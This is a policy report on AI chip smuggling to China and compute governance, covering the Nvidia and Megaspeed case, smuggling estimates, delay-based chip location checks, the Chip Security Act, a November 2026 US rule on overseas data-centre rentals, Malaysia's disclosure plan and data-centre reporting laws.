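Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, has given several accounts of what Nvidia knew. In November 2025 he said that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In autumn 2026 he defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed in particular: "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes him as saying.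 (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells.)

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang still said that Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed. But Broadband Breakfast's *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that he also said chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". The statements are compatible only if "every one" meant every chip already installed. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he also said it was "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where Nvidia's chips end up.

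By then Jensen Huang had briefly lost his job over the case. Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on 11 November after reports about his personal relationships, ruled out his return, and then reinstated him on 22 November, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). One of the relationships was with Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies this, and Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Nvidia has since set up a board committee of independent directors on export controls.

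### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling to China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the researchers estimated the total separately from each end.

To estimate diversion, the researchers added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group connected with Super Micro, make up nine-tenths of this. They reduced the total because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

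The total depends most on that last assumption, the share of smuggling that investigators found. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived and investigators found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they found 10%, and less than 190,000 if they found 80%.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. They based these ranges on the work of reporters who had contacted sellers, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

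To combine many uncertain numbers, they used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
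| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The researchers gave the diversion estimate more weight, but the combined median is closer to the resale estimate. Both sets of results include a few very large totals, and averaging such results raises the median. Averaging also narrowed the range, which is reasonable if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons, but both rely on some of the same news reports.

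The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, enough for about twenty of the 32,000-chip training runs worked out earlier to run at the same time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. These figures exclude chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their rough agreement with Epoch AI provides less support than independent estimates would, since ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method.

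### What a delay can prove

Checking each chip's location would be more direct than estimating how many are missing, but satellite positioning is a poor way to do it. Equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. GPS signals also often fail to get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out.

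The main alternative measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

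Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose that a landmark server in Singapore challenges a chip that should be in Malaysia, and receives the signed reply after 8 milliseconds:

- 8 ms ÷ 2 = 4 ms for each direction
- 4 ms × 200 km per ms = 800 km at most

Hainan, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. Even a radio link at the speed of light would need more than 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Its owner cannot fake this result by delaying the reply, because a delay would make the chip seem farther away.

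The result does not identify a building, or even a country. A circle of 800 kilometres around Singapore also includes much of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand. Servers in other cities would narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle.

A slow reply proves little about a chip's location. If it took 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, so it might be in Hainan, or in Malaysia on a busy network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that test messages often get low priority and take indirect routes, which makes the circles larger than necessary. IAPS puts the method's precision at 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

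To set a distance limit that holds against someone who is trying to cheat, a regulator has to use the physical maximum signal speed. Assuming typical network speeds gives a smaller circle, but the chip could be outside it. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* calculates that a chip replying within 6 milliseconds must be less than 100 kilometres away, which assumes that signals travel at about a sixth of the speed of light in fibre. Over a fast, direct line, the same reply could come from 600 kilometres away.

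The check also depends on the key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose recognising chips by small differences in their hardware instead, a method that identified up to 100% of chips correctly in small tests. A chip that really is in Malaysia may still be working for a customer in Shanghai, because the delay doesn't show who is using the chip or for what.

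Chips in boxes do not reply at all. This is a serious limit in a case like Megaspeed's, where the dispute is partly about boxes. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using several kinds of check together:

| Check | Their rating | Access to the site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | People can forge documents |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, for the set-up | Owners can stage or synthesise the video |
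| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Costs a lot of staff time |
| Delay-based location check | High | Not invasive | Misses chips in transit or storage |

Location checks could run continuously, and an odd result could trigger a visit. Inspectors would also need to guard against fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, alleging that they had shown inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run. A signed reply would also help, because a replica with no working chip cannot produce one.

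Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald think it could be working in about a year, while Scher and Thiergart, who are considering agreements between rival states, allow two to four years. A later version could reveal less about where a chip is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would work out their own position and prove only that they were somewhere permitted.

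### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own monitoring software in December 2025 and now calls it Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on the chips' identity, health, power use and firmware to Nvidia's cloud service (NVIDIA, 2026). The software can also estimate a chip's location, partly from network delays. The program cannot switch a chip off, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can check what it does. At first customers could decline to use the software, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, expected it to do little against smuggling.

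By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang testified to a House panel behind closed doors, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers are to use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

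According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, Nvidia had resisted earlier proposals for tracking hardware by saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Software that a customer knowingly installs is consistent with that statement, though it serves some of the same purposes as a tracking device.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, though Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than that. If the covered chips are as fast on average as those missing from Megaspeed's sites, they amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's percentages imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the software would cover about 1% of it, or 1.5% using the lower figure of 15 million quoted earlier for January 2026. Both totals include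 other companies' chips, so the share of Nvidia's own chips would be higher, but the many chips Nvidia has sold during 2026 would lower it.

The new requirement will raise the number, but it does not cover American data centres or ordinary companies that buy servers for themselves. The customers who signed up while enrolment was optional presumably had the least to hide.

### The Chip Security Act

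Congress may soon make location checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exported or transferred them abroad, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to report diversion or tampering, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate included a version in its annual defence bill.

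On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package before the Act can become law, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The Trump administration had not endorsed the Act in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

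An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, responds by citing Nvidia's own statement that a software version is "technically feasible to develop". The demonstrations on H100s and Nvidia's order to the neoclouds make the industry group's objection hard to maintain for a basic check, though nobody has yet run one across millions of chips whose owners might want to cheat.

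Eastland describes the current bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text keeps that choice, the Commerce Department could accept something much weaker than a signed and timed reply. Cotton's wording also applied only when a chip was about to be exported or change hands abroad, so it would not cover chips already installed overseas until somebody moved or resold them.

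### Who should keep the register

A location check covers only the chips that respond, so noticing when one doesn't requires a list of every chip that should. IAPS therefore recommends combining the checks with a central chip register like the one Sastry and colleagues suggest, and compares it to the registers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones. The comparison is imperfect because a phone is useless if networks block it, while an AI chip can train a model in a private building without anyone's permission.

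A seller can start such a register quickly, because it already has the serial numbers. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a server with 72 restricted Nvidia chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Within three days Gigabyte, which built the server, traced it to a late-2025 shipment to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. But Gigabyte did not know how the server got to Shanghai, and it started tracing it only after reporters found the serial numbers in Chinese documents.

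A seller can refuse further supplies, which is a strong threat while chips are scarce. But it can't search a former customer's warehouse, it loses money when it cuts off a large buyer, and it can monitor only its own products. At Jensen Huang's hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said he could have counted all of Megaspeed's chips only "with his eyes closed", according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2026). A count that outsiders could check would have been a better answer than his word.

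A government can combine the records of all chip makers and punish false entries. It can also question people who have no stake in the sale, such as landlords. American rules can make a data centre liable for restricted chips that its tenants bring in, so a legal advisory on Mondaq tells operators to find out which chips they host and who owns them. But the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that it accredit private auditors to do much of the checking. The bureau would still need the consent of other governments for checks abroad.

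An international body would also need that consent, and chip makers would have to give it their chips' serial numbers. It could cover chips inside the United States, which Nvidia's requirement and the Chip Security Act leave out. A register built on those two measures would omit many of the machines that train frontier models. A rival government would also have to trust the landmark servers and the keys inside the chips, which it would be unlikely to do if an American company controlled both. The body would therefore probably have to run its own servers and test a sample of chips itself.

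## The American rule on data centres abroad and Malaysia's disclosure plan

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them by renting them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. A location check would not reveal the rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule of 19 November 2026 mainly to control such rentals, though the rule also tightened the controls on foundries. It requires a licence for larger rentals rather than banning them, so chip sellers and data centres have to find out who is using the chips.

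### A trigger of about 750 chips

Anyone who sends AI chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that it supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

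Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,840, the limit is easy to convert into chips:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

The National Law Review (2026) gives the same number, which would fill 95 eight-chip servers. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit, either 334 of Nvidia's B200s or five of its 72-chip GB200 racks.

This is far below what a frontier developer needs. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to the total computing that a data centre supplies to companies from the listed countries. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each from the same operator would therefore exceed it together.

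An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole, even if the only link between them is digital. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 46 unrelated data centres, which would give it about as many chips as the 32,000 in the earlier example. Each operator would be under the limit and unaware of the others. The company would struggle to train one large model on these chips, and connecting the sites for that purpose would probably make them count as linked. It could still use the chips for separate experiments or to run a finished model for customers.

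The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States. Chips installed there have never been exported, so the National Law Review concludes that a Chinese company can still rent them without triggering the new licence requirement.

### The customer's customers

The bureau now expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's checks on the companies that rent computing there, and to be able to produce them. The checks must cover who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore have a reason to ask for this information, and data centres that want more chips have a reason to provide it.

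According to Holland & Knight, the licence requirement also applies where a customer from an unlisted country trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to it. A data centre whose customer is a Japanese software firm might therefore need to know who buys that firm's models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask for this information.

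An operator needs a licence if it starts supplying more than the limit to companies from the listed countries after the chips arrive, even if it had no part in the original import. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers shipping without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty.

The rule makes an exception for computing used only by a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content for an online shop or a social media company. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. Since the same chips can do both jobs, the exception depends on the customer's honesty or on someone watching what the chips do. It also requires a report to the bureau with details of the arrangement, including the customer, the amount of computing and the checks performed. Katten notes that the rule's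 preamble seems to give recommender systems only 90 days before they too need a licence, and advises companies to confirm the exception before relying on it.

### What the bureau will learn

The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies. In the other five countries, recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the bureau receives monthly reports on the shipments.

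The exporter, not the exempt American company, files these reports, although Katten's opening summary assigns the duty to the recipient. Each report is due by the first business day of the following month. It lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These details are most of what a chip register would need for each new delivery.

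| Information | Who provides it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications for remote access | Exporter or data-centre operator | Computing below the limit |
| Monthly reports on the five countries | Exporter | Earlier deliveries, and American-owned sites elsewhere |
| Reports on recommender systems | Supplier | Independent evidence of what the chips do |
| Checks on a data centre's customers | Exporter, who must be able to produce them | Customers hidden behind a false owner |

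The bureau could combine these into a fairly good picture of new American-owned capacity in Southeast Asia. It would still lack a complete list of the chips already installed abroad, and it would see many customer checks only if it asked for them.

Licence applications for existing rentals could fill part of that gap. A data centre that was already supplying "significant" computing to companies from the listed countries must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that doesn't apply may therefore be unable to buy its next generation of chips. The applications will give the bureau its first list of large overseas sites serving Chinese companies, though only of those whose operators come forward. The legal basis for the threat is unclear because, as WilmerHale points out, the rule neither defines "significant" for this purpose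 nor identifies the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

Applying also carries a risk. The bureau now maintains that a rule from October 2023 already required a licence if a company from a listed country remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. It asks companies that broke this rule to report themselves. An operator with mostly Chinese customers might therefore apply for permission to continue and, in doing so, supply evidence that it should have stopped in 2023. This risk may discourage operators from revealing what they are doing, which the regime depends on. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before making any disclosure.

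### Whether renting out a chip is an export

American export law traditionally applied when goods, software or technology went abroad. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau reasoned that the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The customer sends in a task and gets back a result, while the chip stays where it is.

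The bureau itself seemed to think that it needed a new law to change this. WilmerHale reports that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended export controls to computing rented through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. The bureau then issued the rule anyway. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that American agencies now use for AI, under an executive order.)

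The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones. It already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in another country, and sending them to a business that will rent them to that company has much the same effect. On this view, the bureau is still regulating shipments of hardware, based on what the hardware will be used for. Export law has long taken the same approach to goods that might go into weapons.

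That argument works well for chips that have yet to leave the factory. It is much weaker for a chip that has been running in Johor for two years, when only the customer renting it changes. The bureau treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chip has not moved and the same company still owns it. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau clearly has the authority for every part of the rule. If a court agreed, it would probably be more willing to uphold the controls on new shipments than those on chips already abroad.

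The claim about 2023 is also open to dispute. The older rule covered chips exported "for an entity" from a listed country, and the bureau now says those words always included the main remote user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's statements about past rentals "contestable". The National Law Review notes that the older rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and that many companies built businesses in Southeast Asia on the assumption that it was allowed. The bureau's own published advice on cloud computing supported that assumption.

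### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader system that the Biden administration had published in its last days, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, as the rule was titled, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for trusted countries and companies. It also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Each customer could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

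Chip companies and some American allies objected to the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and promised a replacement, which took eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure during that time which parts of the rule still applied. The repeal removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and the special authorisation for pre-approved data centres.

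The US government kept the provision that gives it authority over chips made abroad with American technology. It also still claims authority over those chips after they are built into a foreign server.

The Diffusion Rule would have shown the US government where chips were going in most of the world. Its replacement concentrates on five countries and on customers from 25 places, counting Macau. The new rule is cheaper to administer and better suited to keeping computing power away from China, but less useful for finding out how much AI hardware exists in countries such as France or Japan.

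### Malaysia's plan

The American government has warned that if countries tolerate evasion of the new rule, it may restrict imports from them, require more licences, downgrade their status in the export control system or blacklist companies involved. Malaysia has particular reason to take this seriously because it is a large importer of AI chips and has a Megaspeed subsidiary.

Malaysia's trade minister says officials do not know who is importing the chips, and they have asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's buyers. The monthly reports on American-owned sites will not automatically give Malaysia this information, because exporters send them to Washington. The US government could end up with better records on Malaysia's data centres than Malaysia's own government has.

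Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 of them are operating. The government plans a law that would make data centres disclose the AI chips they hold, and the bill should come in 2027. The 62 projects not yet operating give the government a chance to make owners record chips as they arrive, which is easier than reconstructing the history of chips already installed. But the American deadline for existing rentals falls in February, so operators may have to settle their position under the American rule before Malaysia can demand the same information.

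The disclosure would cover only chips under American export controls. That is sensible if the purpose is to satisfy Washington, but it would leave out a data centre full of Huawei chips. The coverage would presumably also change whenever American officials revised their definitions. A government that wanted to know how much AI computing takes place on its territory would ask about all accelerators above a certain speed, whoever made them.

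Much will also depend on how detailed the disclosures are. A yearly total for each building would help officials plan the electricity grid, but they would need a full chip register to find diverted chips. They could then compare the register with Nvidia's sales records, if Washington or Nvidia agreed to share them, and visit the sites where the two did not match.

### Checking the count against the electricity meter

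Electricity is an attractive check because the grid company already measures it and an operator can't run chips without it. An AI chip, together with its share of the server, draws somewhere between 1.22 and 1.75 kilowatts at full load, depending on the model. Suppose that the computers in a data centre draw 100 megawatts:

- 100,000 kW ÷ 1.75 kW per chip ≈ 57,000 chips
- 100,000 kW ÷ 1.22 kW per chip ≈ 82,000 chips

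The difference is 25,000 chips before considering that some of them may be idle. A chip waiting for work still draws power, but less of it, so a partly idle site holds more chips than its meter suggests. The meter may also include cooling, in which case there are fewer. The table assumes an average load of 72% in one case, and that cooling and other overheads take a quarter of the electricity in another:

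| What the 100 MW covers | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|
| Computers only, at full load | 57,000 | 82,000 |
| Computers only, at 72% of full load | 79,000 | 114,000 |
| The whole site, with the computers at full load | 43,000 | 61,000 |

An inspector who knows the chip models and where the meter is can narrow these ranges considerably. Idle capacity is harder to account for because it changes from hour to hour. Ordinary cloud servers in the same building would add to the uncertainty.

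Even a good estimate would miss the numbers of chips that matter under the American rule. The 758 H100s that trigger a licence draw about one megawatt, or 1% of the reading. Removing a 72-chip server like the one found in Shanghai would cut consumption by about an eighth of 1%, which is less than it might change when a customer finishes a job.

The meter is better at exposing large lies. If an operator declares 20,000 chips and its computers draw 100 megawatts, the declared chips can account for at most 35 of them, and the operator has to explain the rest. The opposite case, in which the computers draw too little power, is more relevant to smuggling. A company that has imported 80,000 chips but uses only five megawatts can't have most of them switched on. They may still be in boxes or in another country, so an inspector would have reason to visit the site.

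### What a landlord can see

A disclosure law for "data centres" must also specify which company it covers. Many data centres are colocation sites, where the owner supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants keep their own servers in locked cages or halls. The owner can measure each tenant's electricity use and may see crates arriving, but it has no password for the servers, and the data going in and out is normally encrypted.

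The tenant may be a cloud company with customers of its own. Suppose a landlord in Johor rents a hall to a cloud company from Singapore, which rents 1,000 H100s to a software firm that is training a model for a client in Shanghai. Perhaps only the software firm knows about the client, yet the client's identity determines whether the arrangement needs an American licence.

Katten advises data-centre owners and lenders to address the problem in their contracts. Tenants would have to state what they use the computing for, promise not to resell it to restricted companies and accept audits. Such clauses help honest landlords and make it easier to evict tenants who lie. But they do not let a landlord see what tenants are computing, and most tenants would refuse to rent from a landlord who could, because their models and customers' data would be exposed.

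Malaysia could therefore ask landlords for a list of tenants and each tenant's power use, and ask the chips' owners for serial numbers and customers. The landlords' figures would provide a modest check on the tenants' reports. If only landlords had to report, they would mostly pass on what tenants had told them.

### Who can demand an answer

A host government has authority over every data centre on its territory, whoever owns it, and can send inspectors. Another government can exercise authority over the same data centre through the company that runs it. American companies operate 48%, by value, of the 775 data-centre projects outside the United States covered by one study. The US government could order those companies to report on their foreign sites in much the same way as on their domestic ones, without first asking Malaysia or any other host country.

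That would quickly reach a large part of the world's overseas capacity. The figure measures the value of the projects rather than the number of AI chips in them, so the share of AI computing could be higher or lower. An American operator that only runs the building has the same problem with its tenants as any other data-centre landlord.

For the remaining 52%, Washington has to rely on its leverage over the supply of chips. Most advanced chips depend on American technology, and operators want to keep buying them, so Washington can use the November rule to impose requirements on a Malaysian or Emirati company. It would have less leverage if those operators could buy enough good chips from Huawei. The host state's reporting rules would then matter much more, because the operators would still be subject to Malaysian or Emirati law.

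The American government may also change the 48%. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has spoken of restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow. If American operators sold their foreign sites to local companies, the same chips might keep running in the same buildings, but Washington would lose its most direct way of asking about them.

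## Data-centre reporting laws in the United States and the European Union

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the US Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its location and computing power. President Trump revoked the Order in January 2025, before the department had finished its permanent reporting rule.

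The European Union has collected reports from data centres since September 2024. Its law is meant to save energy, so it covers far more buildings than the American rule would have, but it doesn't require the reports to state how many AI chips the buildings contain.

### An industrial survey under defence law

The Order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. Officials can use it to demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI. The Bureau said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing advanced models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough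 for military use.

The Act let the bureau start quickly, without waiting for Congress. It sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months after the Order. But the defence argument justifies some of the reports better than others. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is plainly a defence matter. But companies would also have had to report any cluster that was fast enough, whatever its use, and a cluster that ranks advertisements is less obviously a defence matter.

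Under the September 2024 proposal, companies would have emailed the bureau every quarter about any cluster above the threshold that they were acquiring or building, or planned to acquire or build within six months. The bureau would have replied with questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would then have had 14 days to complete any partial answer and seven days to clarify anything else. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop emailing. The advance notice would have been especially useful because a regulator who learns of a cluster during construction can ask questions before anyone trains a model on it.

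The proposal's list of topics for the bureau's questions includes training plans, security, the ownership of model weights and the results of safety tests. It omits the location and capacity of clusters, although the Order required reporting of both. The bureau could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive.

Developers would also have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Because frontier developers rent much of their hardware, the run and the cluster would often have been reported by different companies. If Anthropic trained a model on Amazon's chips, Anthropic would have reported the run and Amazon would have reported the cluster. Officials could then have checked whether the cluster was large enough for the run. According to Bernabei and colleagues, the Order also told cloud companies to identify their customers. This would have helped officials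 match the two reports.

### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

The proposed rule defined a large cluster as a set of machines connected by links faster than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the threshold corresponds to two quite different clusters:

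- 10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16 bits
- 10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8 bits

The rule did not specify a bit length, so a company with 75,000 H100s would have been above the threshold at 8 bits and below it at 16. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest that the faster, 8-bit speed counts. But the company could have replied that the rule covered speed "for AI training", and that it trained its models with 16-bit numbers.

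The bureau had been careful about two similar problems. It excluded sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles its advertised speed. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry usually does. If companies could have counted the pair as one, they would have needed twice as many chips to reach the threshold. Leaving the precision open allowed another factor of two back in, and newer chips make the problem worse. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 and can also work with 4-bit numbers:

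| Chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | Not available |
| B200 | 44,000 | 22,000 | 11,000 |

The American export rules already use a measure that solves this problem, total processing performance (TPP), which gives an H100 about the same score at 8 bits as at 16. A threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would have equalled 101,000 H100s at either precision. That is 133 times the limit in the November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

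Even the lower reading would have left out some sites capable of frontier training. At 40% efficiency, 101,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 32,000 H100s in the earlier example would take 90 days but fall below the threshold at either precision. Their owner would not have had to report them, and the government would have learned about the run only from the developer. An owner could also have split a large cluster in two by connecting the halves with a slower link, although this would have made the cluster less useful for training a single model.

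### Cost, secrecy and revocation

The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. At an assumed $100 an hour, the reports would have cost the industry $500,000 a year. That is less than the $566,000 it would cost to rent a cluster of 101,000 H100s, the 16-bit threshold, for one hour at the $5.60 per chip-hour used earlier.

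Keeping the reports secret would have been harder than paying for them. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on storing it. The Defense Production Act prohibits publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, but that doesn't protect the reports from spies. The cluster reports needed to include little more than an owner, an address and a capacity, so the bureau could have stored them separately from the reports on developers' security measures and their models' dangerous abilities.

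Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds (Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The objection is stronger against the duty on models than against the duty on clusters, because the amount of computing is a rough stand-in for how dangerous a model might be, whereas a cluster's computing power is itself what the government wanted to know.

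The proposal had a procedure for incomplete answers, but none for checking whether answers were true or for finding companies that did not report. The Act would have allowed inspections. Because so few companies were involved, the bureau could also have compared their reports with chip makers' sales records.

None of this happened, because the reporting duty rested on an executive order, which a new president revoked without needing Congress's approval. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the Act to require reporting again if Congress keeps renewing it.

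### American proposals since the revocation

Under the November 2026 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security receives monthly reports on new chips going to American-owned data centres in Malaysia, but not to those in Virginia. Recent proposals in Washington mostly deal with what AI companies do with their models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), published by the Institute for Progress in August 2026, discusses two current bills with reporting requirements that would not cover the location of chips. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend incident reports to models used only internally.

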